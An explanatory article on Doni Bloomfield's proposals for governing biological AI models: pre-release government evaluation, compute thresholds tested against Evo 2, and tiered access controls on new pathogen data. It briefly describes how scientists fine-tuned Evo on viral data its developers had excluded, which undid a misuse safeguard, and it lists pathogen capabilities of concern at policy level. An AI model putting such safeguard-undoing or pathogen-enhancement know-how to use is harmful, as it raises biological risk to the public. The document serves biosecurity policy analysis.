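# Doni Bloomfield on governing AI-enabled biological risks through law and policy

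## Who Doni Bloomfield is and what problem the work addresses

Doni Bloomfield is an associate professor at Fordham Law School who works on biosecurity, intellectual property and the law of scientific research. Since 2024 he has written a series of papers, mostly with scientists at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, about AI models trained on biological data such as gene and protein sequences. These models can speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. Bloomfield and his co-authors worry that later versions could also help someone create a pathogen that starts a pandemic. They want governments to lower that risk by law while leaving nearly all biological research alone.

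He came to the subject from the business of medicine. According to Fordham Law School's *Doni Bloomfield* profile, he earned a degree in economic history from the University of Chicago, covered biotechnology for Bloomberg News in Boston, and then earned a law degree from Yale. He clerked for Judge Timothy Dyk of the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, and for Judge Patricia Millett of the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies. As a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Medical School, he studied drug patents. One 2022 paper is about companies that prolong a monopoly by patenting the safe use of a drug. He was also a senior research associate at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats and where several of his co-authors work. He joined Fordham in 2024.

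The Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics research, has named Bloomfield a Faculty Scholar in its class of 2028. According to the foundation's profile, *Doni Bloomfield, JD*, he will use its support to survey what AI can now do in biology, examine how past attempts to control dual-use information turned out, and propose a way to regulate AI models that weighs biosecurity against scientific progress and liberty. The profile says his interests also include the danger that information controls pose to civil liberties.

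### The papers, their authors and their funders

Six works carry most of the argument.

- August 2024: Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, proposed that governments evaluate a narrow class of advanced biological models before release.
- May 2025: Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, worked out which abilities such evaluations should look for first.
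- 2025: Bloomfield, in *The Republic of Science Grants*, an early draft of a law article, argued that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of science, regulates researchers through the conditions on its grants.
- February 2026: Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, again in *Science*, proposed limits on access to a small share of new pathogen data.
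- February 2026: Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper for a machine-learning workshop, sorted that data into five tiers and matched each tier with security measures.
- July 2026: Bloomfield (2026), in *Export Controls as Intellectual Property Regulation*, traced how the US government has for more than a century used export controls, the laws that restrict transfers of goods and technical information to foreigners, to hold back inventions it considers dangerous.

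Bloomfield wrote the science-policy papers with others, so their proposals are not his alone. He and Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, contributed equally to the 2024 article, which has ten authors. Pannu is the first of eight authors on the 2025 paper, and Bloomfield is the second. On the 2026 *Science* article, Bloomfield is the first of twelve authors and Pannu is the last. Bloomfield, Pannu and Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND contributed equally to the workshop paper. Bloomfield is the sole author of only the grants draft and the export-control article.

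Some of the co-authors build the kind of system they want to see regulated. Three co-authors on the 2024 article had worked on Evo, a model that reads and generates genomes, and two on the 2025 paper had helped build a system in which a language model plans and runs chemistry experiments. Their experience makes it harder to dismiss the proposals as the work of outsiders unfamiliar with the technology.

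The law articles concern the same question but focus on government power. A reviewer of the export-control article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, explains the link well. Patents and trade secrets let inventors capture some of the good their ideas do for other people, while export controls, on Bloomfield's account, deal with some of the harm. A dataset that helps both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme has both kinds of effect. The grants draft is relevant to who could regulate such a dataset, because a grant condition binds only an institution that takes the money.

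Open Philanthropy supported Bloomfield and three of his co-authors on the 2024 article. Effective Giving, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the NIH supported others. For the workshop paper, Bloomfield received support from the Greenwall Foundation. Open Philanthropy funded several of his co-authors, in two cases through gifts to RAND, and the other funders included the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Horizon Institute and the NIH. According to the workshop paper, no funder had a role in the research or in the decision to publish. Readers should still know that much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long taken pandemic and AI risks seriously, although this does not count against the arguments.

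### What a biological AI model is

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers written questions using a large language model, which has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A biological AI model works with biological data, such as protein and genome sequences. Given the sequence of a protein, it might predict the protein's folded shape, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models do. Given part of a genome, it might propose a continuation, or estimate whether a mutation would help or hurt the organism. Pannu and colleagues point out that an evaluator checking for danger can test a chatbot with written questions, but needs separate computational tasks to test a genome model.

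Bloomfield and his co-authors define a biological AI model broadly, as one trained on, or capable of meaningfully manipulating, substantial quantities of biological data. The second half of that definition can include general-purpose systems that have become good enough at biology, and in 2024 they expected more and more general tools to qualify. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a June 2026 paper, uses a narrower definition that covers models trained on substantial quantities of biological data other than natural language. The broader definition is less likely to go out of date, but it is harder to apply and makes the difference between biological models and chatbots a matter of degree.

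Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than training from scratch. Academic developers normally publish their weights.

Evo's early history shows why these two ideas matter to the policy argument. To guard against misuse, Evo's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. They then published the weights, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had fine-tuned Evo with data on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, but the precaution had not stopped people who downloaded the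 model from adding the kind of data its developers had left out.

### Dual-use research and made-to-order DNA

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. An experiment showing how a flu virus might start to spread between mammals can help public-health agencies prepare, but it could also help someone who wants such a virus. US policy calls the most worrying work of this kind "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research with legitimate aims whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. Only a tiny fraction of biology fits this definition.

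Pannu and colleagues applied the idea to software. For each kind of experiment that US policy already singles out for risk assessment, they asked what a model would have to do to produce a similar result. They call these abilities capabilities of concern, and one example is predicting or designing changes that make a pathogen more transmissible. They would prioritize capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because an outbreak that spreads from person to person has no natural limit, whereas a toxin harms only the people it reaches. This leaves out many smaller dangers, and Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional laboratory safety practice gives more attention to common, less severe accidents.

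A model's design is only a file, and someone has to make the physical molecule before anyone can study or use it. Most laboratories send the sequence to a company, which manufactures the DNA or RNA and ships it. Most of modern biology depends on this routine trade. The seller can also check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is, a practice known as synthesis screening.

### Two routes to harm

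Biological weapons are hard to make, as Bloomfield stressed in a 2026 interview with Fordham Now, the university's news site. He noted that some states and several well-funded terrorist groups have tried and failed. He worries that AI will make them easier to produce, and he described two ways it could.

General chatbots offer the first route. Bloomfield said that tools like ChatGPT and Claude, if their safeguards are too weak, could one day help people without expertise make an infectious agent, which only trained people can do now. Specialised biological models offer the other route, because they could help design a virus directly. They can find connections that humans miss, and might reduce work that once took months or years to days or weeks. The result could be a pathogen worse than those found in nature, and the person using the model may well be an expert already.

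The proposals mainly target the specialised models. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu likewise said that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Part of the reason for this focus is that the specialised models have been neglected. Pannu and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found that the few published biosecurity studies mostly dealt with language models. They found no published third-party assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least announced thresholds for biological danger in their own products. The European Union's AI Act does not cover models used only for scientific research.

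How near the danger is remains a matter of judgement, but the evidence for it has grown. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that biological models might not yet be able to contribute substantially to a pandemic pathogen, and based their case on the speed of progress. The following year, researchers at Stanford used a biological model to design modified viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli* more effectively than natural ones. Those viruses cannot infect people, as Bloomfield noted, and they might one day help against antibiotic-resistant infections. But he asked what would happen if somebody tried the same with a virus that infects humans. By September 2026, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, was citing AI's part in producing novel viruses as a reason to build layered defences before the capability matures. This evidence does not show that a model can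 design a human pandemic virus, but it makes it difficult to maintain that AI design of working viruses is only a theoretical possibility.

A fair objection to putting so much weight on specialised models is that they are increasingly being combined with language models. Pannu and colleagues saw early signs in 2025 that language models can help people operate biological models they could not otherwise use, and the 2026 *Science* article opens by describing scientists' rapid progress in combining the two. A novice with a capable AI agent could then benefit from both. Other experts also give more attention to general-purpose models. The prevention chapter of *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, devotes about nineteen pages to them and about four each to biological data and biological AI tools. Bloomfield's proposals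 are best read as addressing one part of the problem, since they would do little about a chatbot that coaches a beginner through work with a known pathogen.

### Where law could intervene

For a specialised model to contribute to an outbreak, a developer must have data from which the model can learn what makes a pathogen dangerous. Someone with bad intentions, or a careless researcher, must then get hold of the trained model, and someone must turn a design it produces into physical DNA or RNA. Law could intervene at any of these three points.

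Bloomfield and his co-authors have wanted rules at all three since 2024. They first emphasized government review of AI models before release, but by 2026 they had shifted their focus to the data used to train them. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces that proposal to the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering. Bloomfield gave Fordham Now another reason for the move, saying that regulating the models themselves would be difficult because the ability to create them is becoming "relatively cheap and diffuse." The group has consistently supported legally required screening of DNA orders as a necessary but insufficient safeguard.

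## Government review of biological AI models before release

In the group's first proposal, published in 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues asked national governments to pass laws requiring pre-release evaluation of a small class of advanced biological models. They argued that future models could substantially help someone create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, that developers' voluntary promises to check for that danger will not be enough, and that a narrow mandatory review would burden science little. The third premise is important because a precaution that imposes little burden can be worth taking even when the danger is uncertain or years away.

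### The danger from future models

The authors argue that because biological models are general tools, a model that can design a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy could also design a more dangerous virus that escapes vaccine immunity. They expected the models of 2024 to show no substantial risk on their proposed tests, because too little data linked a pathogen's genes to its behaviour and nobody had an automated way to make and study new pathogens in large numbers. A model trained only on natural pathogens may also struggle to design one with properties far outside anything evolution has produced.

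The authors expected these limits to weaken. Robotic laboratories might one day produce data in bulk and feed it back into a model, and evidence already suggested that models could design molecules unlike those in nature. Scientists could already collect good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and the cost was likely to fall. Anita Cicero, a co-author at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told TIME that without proper oversight the risks could appear "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less", a range too wide to establish how urgent the problem is.

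Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who helps run the biodefense graduate programme at George Mason University, thought the call for rules was premature. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported her view that producing biological weapons remains very complicated, even with all the information AI can provide. She argued that governments need to understand what biological models can do before they regulate them. Cicero replied that people should listen to what AI developers expect of the next generation of models. She added that automated laboratories, including ones that customers run remotely, could reduce the expertise an experiment requires.

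Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is strong against restricting models now but weaker against requiring evaluations, which are one way to find out what a model can do. Pannu and colleagues made a similar point in 2025, when they argued that measurements showing that the vast majority of biological models lack the capabilities of concern would be very useful. Governments could also pay for such studies without requiring anyone to take part. The best reply is probably that legislation takes years, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

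Some of the evidence she wanted has since become available. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, an assessment of models that learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text, noted that researchers had mostly judged the genomes such models write by their statistical resemblance to real ones. At that point, nobody had made a genome written by Evo 2, the successor to Evo, and tested it in living cells. The Stanford bacteriophages of 2025, bacteria-killing viruses that scientists designed with genomic language models, were an advance because they worked in the laboratory. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the result raised concerns that someone could use similar approaches on small viruses with pandemic potential. The result does not refute Ouagrham-Gormley's point about weapons, because skilled scientists did the laboratory work and used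 viruses harmless to people.

### Why voluntary promises may not be enough

In early 2024, developers of biological models published a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, to run them before releasing a model, and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. TIME counted 175 signatories that August. Cicero and Tom Inglesby, both co-authors of the *Science* article, signed as supporters.

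Bloomfield and colleagues call these commitments important but say more is needed, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and the field has no standard way of assessing risk. They also point out that society does not rely on voluntary agreements alone to protect people in medical research or to contain live Ebola virus.

The later record mostly supports them. Pannu and colleagues noted that the signatories had not defined the dangerous capabilities they promised to test for. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Most of these models pose no substantial risk and may need no safeguard, but the figure still suggests that developers rarely add protections voluntarily.

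Some people in industry and government have reached the same view about AI more broadly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory national rules, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. A month later, Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action as well as voluntary safeguards.

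### Which models would need review

Whether the review would be cheap depends on how few models it covers. Bloomfield and colleagues would start with a model that meets either part of a two-part test:

- The developer used very large computing resources to train it on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. Their example of "very large" is more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps.
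- The developer used less computing power but trained it on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. Their example is new data linking the genes of viruses to the capacity for pandemic spread.

Other models would need no review. The authors thought that trying to control a very large part of AI research would probably do more harm than good. They would let regulators revise the definition within limits, perhaps to include AI systems that can run laboratory experiments on their own, even if they weren't trained on biological data.

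The 10²⁶ figure in the *Science* article came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to Pannu and colleagues, the order also required developers of large models trained mainly on biological sequences to report them to the Commerce Department if training took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of that figure. Reporting is less burdensome than evaluation, so a higher threshold for evaluation is defensible, but 10²⁶ is still very permissive for biological models.

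### The test applied to three models

Evo 2 shows how permissive. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model with 40 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA sequence. A standard way to estimate training compute is to multiply these two figures together and then by six:

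6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 22 times the 2023 reporting threshold but only about 2% of 10²⁶. The second part of the test does not cover Evo 2 either, because its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data and published that data along with the weights. Evo 2 therefore escapes review, although its developers believed it was the largest fully open language model at the time. That may be the right result for the model as released, since its predictions about proteins from viruses that infect humans were useless. Pannu and two coauthors on the *Science* article are also among Evo 2's authors.

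Suppose a laboratory measures how genetic changes affect a virus's ability to spread, keeps the results private and trains a small model on them. The second part of the test would cover this model, which is close to an example that Bloomfield and colleagues give. But they don't specify the lower computing threshold for this part, so regulators could set it too high to include a small model. The laboratory could also publish its data, and once the data were widely accessible, the next model trained on them would no longer meet the test, although it could be just as dangerous.

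In the third case, someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on public viral sequences, as happened to the first Evo within weeks of its release. The test would not cover the resulting model. Fine-tuning needs little computing power, and a fine-tuned version of Evo 2 would remain far below 10²⁶ even if regulators added the computing used to train the original model. The second part of the test does not apply because the viral data are public. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that oversight policies would have to account for fine-tuning after release, but their test has no provision for it. Evaluators could fine-tune a model themselves before its release to see what other people might make of it, but this would help only with models that qualify for review.

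The gap is serious because the best evidence for the first premise, the bacteriophage work, came from genomic language models, and Evo 2 is among the largest of these. A threshold of 10²³ would bring Evo 2 under review, but it would also cover more harmless academic models as developers use more computing power. That would make it harder to keep the promise of little burden on science.

In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Pannu, Cicero, Inglesby and two colleagues proposed reviewing some models before training begins. A model would need review, regardless of the computing power used, if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Developers can often predict a model's capabilities because many biological models have one specific purpose. For example, a model fine-tuned to predict how a human virus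 evades immunity would need review.

The weakness is that the process relies on researchers to report their own projects. The authors concede that some may not do so if they could lose resources or future funding after a review, and a person with bad intentions would not volunteer. They would make the process voluntary at first and mandatory only after it had proved workable.

### How the review would work

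Under the 2024 proposal, Congress would authorise a federal agency, which the proposal does not name, to put advanced biological models through an independent safety and security evaluation before release. The agency would design its tests with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently created to evaluate AI models, and with help from other governments and specialists in machine learning, infectious disease, ethics and biosecurity. Officials would update the tests often. Many AI evaluations already run automatically, which should make reviews faster and more consistent.

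Some abilities are too risky to test directly. To confirm that a model can design a more dangerous pathogen, someone would have to make the pathogen. The authors suggest proxy tests instead. For example, evaluators could check whether an AI-controlled robotic laboratory can produce a harmless pathogen without human help. They might measure the percentage of steps that AI has fully automated, and officials would decide in advance what percentage counts as a meaningful increase in capability. A developer would then know the standard before the test, and officials could not change it after seeing the result.

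A proxy test is useful only if success on the safe task predicts success on the dangerous one. If it doesn't, officials could wrongly conclude that a model that fails the test is safe. The link between the two tasks may be hard to establish without doing the dangerous experiment, and Pannu and colleagues describe laboratory validation as an ongoing challenge for safety testing.

After seeing the results, officials would start with a presumption of openness. If the results justified restrictions, officials could limit who may use the model or require the developer to offer it only through an application programming interface (API). Users would then send requests to a model on the developer's computers and never receive its weights, so they could not freely alter it.

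The requirement would apply regardless of who paid for the research. Private companies have built some of the leading biological models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold series, and the authors expected industry's share to grow as training used more computing power. A condition on federal grants would not cover companies that take no federal money. A broader rule has precedent in the Food and Drug Administration's requirement that human trials supporting a drug application meet ethical standards, even when a company funds them.

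The authors say the review must have enough money to work quickly, but they do not estimate what it would cost, how long it would take or how many models it would cover. Their third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* warns that slow or inconsistent mandatory reviews could push development towards places with weak oversight, and that very few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security together. That paper discusses reviews before training, but both problems would also affect reviews before release.

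### What evaluators would test for

The *Science* article gave only a few examples of dangerous capabilities. Pannu and colleagues added much of the detail the following year. They argue that evaluators should test for capabilities rather than organise their work around a list of dangerous pathogens. Modern biotechnology can move traits from one organism to another, so a model might help make something dangerous that is on no list. Lists can also give people a false sense of security, though they are easy to follow and remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

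Their table arranges capabilities of concern under two groups of experimental outcomes, taken from US policy:

| Group | Outcomes that call for assessment |
|---|---|
| Dual-use research of concern | Greater transmissibility, virulence, toxicity or environmental stability; a change in the hosts a pathogen can infect; evasion of detection, treatment or existing immunity; greater susceptibility in a host population |
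| Pathogens with pandemic potential | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans; creating, reconstructing or transferring an eradicated or potential pandemic pathogen |

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to assess both groups but to begin with the second, because they prioritise pandemic-scale harm, including comparable disasters among animals and plants. When they wrote, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the AI capabilities in the table, the design of viral variants that evade existing immunity.

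These categories are still too general to use as tests. Someone has to turn each one into a task suited to a particular kind of model, and there are few examples to copy. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2 reused a benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins.

Pannu and colleagues also propose deciding, before testing begins, what should follow from each result. As early examples, they cite OpenAI, which had defined four levels of risk, and Anthropic, which had set a threshold based on how much better people answered questions relevant to biological weapons with its model than with Google alone. If a biological model crossed a threshold, the response might be to remove dangerous information from it, restrict access or send it to the government for a risk-benefit assessment. Developers would disclose these requirements before training, to reassure the public that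 they will not release models that pose serious biological risks.

### Why begin in the United States

Bloomfield and colleagues wanted every government to adopt such rules but thought the United States was a promising place to start. To support this, they looked up author affiliations for 59 publications on biological models, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. They found that 58% of the publications had at least one US author, compared with 19% for the United Kingdom and 14% each for China and Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US author. One of the two exceptions was a modified version of a model from Meta, a US company.

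US law could therefore have reached much of the field in 2024, including most of the largest models. But the survey counted authors, and one American co-author does not necessarily bring a foreign laboratory's model under US law. It also covered a single moment in a fast-moving field. The authors wanted countries to harmonise their standards so that developers could not choose the weakest. If harmonisation proved slow, they thought the countries with the most advanced AI should prioritise effective evaluations over international uniformity.

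### The rules in late 2026

The United States has since moved away from the system Bloomfield and colleagues hoped to build on. In January 2025 the incoming administration revoked the 2023 executive order and with it the reporting requirement for large biological models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has no power to require the kind of review the authors proposed.

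A newer executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it qualifies. The order states that the section establishing this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

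In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) say this suits biology poorly, because assessing a model's behaviour may take weeks or months and the necessary experts are spread across universities, hospitals and public-health laboratories. They would end the waiting period when specific work was complete, such as an independent audit or an update to DNA-screening software.

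In September 2026 six of the largest AI companies made further promises, signing a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also does not cover the universities and research institutes that develop most biological models.

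The EU AI Act sets binding rules for AI models, but not for those used only for scientific research. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce biological risks, although GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they have considerable discretion over how. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The lab is meant to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

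*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reported in June 2026 that there were no legally binding requirements anywhere to reduce the misuse risks of biological models. None of the measures since then has changed that, so no government appears to require the review that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

Congress is considering something similar for AI in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while SAFE AI would have government evaluators test models. All three target frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Whether they would cover a specialised biological model depends on how they define "frontier AI". A threshold of 10²⁶ operations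 would again miss Evo 2.

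## Controlling access to new pathogen data

In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that governments act before anyone has trained a model. They asked governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict access to a narrow set of new pathogen data and leave almost all other biological data open.

The main reason for the change is that biological models are becoming cheap to build and academics usually share them. Pannu said in March 2026 on *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that researchers benefit so much from open models that securing them looked like "a pretty intractable approach". By contrast, relatively few people produce the most sensitive data, because doing so takes money, a laboratory and trained staff. Bloomfield told Fordham Now that the group was aiming at data that doesn't exist yet, which means governments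 can still decide who gets it.

The proposal relies on the distinction between sequence data, which record the order of the letters in a genome, and functional data, which record what a change in the sequence does, such as making a virus spread more easily. Sequence data are abundant. Pannu says that GenBank, a US government-supported public archive, holds more than 40 petabytes of them, mostly without any note of what the sequences do. Functional data are scarce, and Pannu and colleagues had already identified that scarcity in 2025 as a barrier to more capable models.

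Controlling data would also close a gap in the 2024 proposal, whose two-part test stopped covering models trained on sensitive data once that data became widely accessible. It might even help open models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue in the workshop paper that releasing a model is less worrying if people cannot easily get the data that would give it dangerous abilities. Even with data rules, Pannu said, a model trained on the most restricted data would itself need restrictions, since publishing it would defeat the purpose of restricting the data.

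### Does training data determine what a model can do?

The best evidence comes from developers who deliberately left data out. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein-design model ESM3, compared versions trained with and without viral proteins, and the version without them did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 had no version trained on the excluded data for comparison, but it also did badly on the kind of virus its developers had left out. Some of the researchers behind the workshop paper later found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing kind of data restored some of that ability.

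These results support the view that data matters, but only partly support the proposal, because the developers removed sequences, whereas the strictest controls would apply to functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues say they are assuming that functional data is especially important. They reason that living things are complicated and noisy, so a genome alone may not reveal how a virus will behave.

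They also give a reason to doubt this assumption. Several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and they cite the Stanford bacteriophage work as an example. They write that the framework would need revision if large models can generalise well enough from sequences. That could be a bigger problem than "revision" suggests, because so much sequence data is already public. They want researchers to test the assumption by training models with and without particular datasets and measuring what each model can do.

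Other scientists doubt that developers can exclude only the dangerous data. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that developers can't feasibly identify in advance which data points to exclude to prevent risky predictions while preserving related useful ones. They would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hold back research. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, notes that some experts also question whether excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

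Bloomfield and colleagues' plan restricts access to the data but does not ban training on them, so an approved vaccine team could still use them. This addresses much of the concern about lost benefits, but somebody still has to decide which data are risky.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu told Axios that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so some were guessing and leaving out viral data. The Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), a first attempt at such guidance, sort data by what an AI model could probably learn from it. Each level keeps the controls of the previous one and adds more.

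| Level | Kind of data | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | Data that teach general patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, stability in the environment and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
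| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, with work in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural forms, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening before access, with the tightest monitoring |

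The BDL names resemble those of the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment, but the two scales do not correspond, so data at BDL-3 need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would fall into BDL-0 and that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer, but she said that nobody has counted. Private laboratories are the hardest to count. All four restricted levels concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would stay open.

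BDL-1 is the hardest level to justify. It could cover new sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants, including those that a public-health laboratory collects while tracking flu. The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 are most relevant to this kind of data, but public archives already hold a lot of it. Restricting new sequences would therefore affect many researchers for a fairly small gain in security. The case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 is stronger, provided the assumption about functional data is correct.

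### How a trusted research environment works

For the upper levels, Bloomfield and colleagues borrow the trusted research environment from medical privacy. The data stay on secure computers, approved researchers send code to run there, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patient records in England this way, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative does something similar in the United States.

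The NIH has tried two ways of deciding who can access its data. A committee made up entirely of federal employees reviewed every request to use dbGaP, its archive of human genetic data, and many researchers disliked this arrangement. Its All of Us health research programme puts more weight on the researcher's credentials. The researcher's institution signs a contract taking responsibility, and the researcher completes training, passes an exam, accepts a code of conduct and posts a public description of each study. By December 2024 more than 1,000 institutions had signed. The All of Us method looks better suited to BDL-1 and BDL-2, where the user's identity matters most. At BDL-3 officials would also have to approve how the data is used.

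This arrangement suits ordinary statistical studies better than AI training. A trained model can retain traces of its data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. A scientist could therefore build a useful model and be unable to publish it. All of Us also keeps models inside its own system, which is why the National Academies doubted that it was a suitable template for governing AI training data.

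The existing examples show that many researchers can work in such environments, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that none involves large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters or deals with big cloud companies. They also say that several of the monitoring tools they assign to the higher levels need further development. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Pannu would have universities and other institutions run the environments to government standards, because researchers have often been unhappy with government-built ones.

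### Who would make the decisions

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the classification rules and revise them regularly as the science changed. Bloomfield and colleagues designed it to avoid what they think went wrong in earlier oversight of research.

One of the authors' complaints about US policy on dual-use research is that it is vague. It requires scientists to judge whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen, and two careful people may answer differently. The authors want rules based on facts such as the virus family, the trait a laboratory will measure and the quantity of data. Their own draft levels do not meet this standard yet, because each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, the same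 phrase they criticise. They leave the Board to replace the phrase.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral enforcer, because they think bodies that fund or conduct research may not be objective enough about its risks. The NIH both funds research and oversees it, and it leaves much of the oversight to committees at the institutions doing the work. Institutional or regional committees would still do routine reviews, partly because a central board could not handle everything. The Board, or a group it chose, would review the more worrying experiments.

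NIH committees can also take months to answer a request for genetic data. Scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. To avoid these problems, the new system would guarantee researchers a decision within a set time and let them appeal to an independent body, as people already can with some Environmental Protection Agency decisions. The workshop paper does not specify the time limit or the penalty for ignoring the rules.

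The rules would bind private companies as well as universities. They would apply only to new data, since Pannu considers it impossible to remove existing data from the internet. If Congress did not act soon, the NIH could issue a first version for the institutions it funds. It has issued similar policies before, including rules on human subjects at its own research hospital and guidelines on genetic engineering after the 1975 Asilomar conference. Bloomfield and colleagues offer an NIH-only system only as a stopgap because it would not cover private laboratories.

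### One dataset from classification to appeal

Suppose a vaccine company that takes no federal money wants to study a family of respiratory viruses that infect people. It plans to measure how genetic differences affect the viruses' ability to evade immunity.

Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. For a study of immune evasion in a virus family that infects humans, the scientist would likely choose BDL-3. A regional committee would then review that choice by a fixed deadline. It might raise the project to BDL-4 because the family has pandemic potential and some of the variants could evade immunity better than known natural forms.

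The company could appeal, arguing that it would study only variants already in circulation. If the independent body agreed, the data would return to BDL-3 and go into a trusted research environment. A university team that wanted to train a vaccine-design model would apply for approval of that use, train the model inside the environment and take out only results that had passed a check.

In this example, the company has to classify its data before the experiment, but whether the data belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4 can depend on the results. If one variant unexpectedly turned out to be much better at evading immunity, somebody would have to reclassify the dataset, but the workshop paper sets out no procedure for doing so. A duty to report surprising results would be a natural addition.

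### What the Asilomar researchers endorsed

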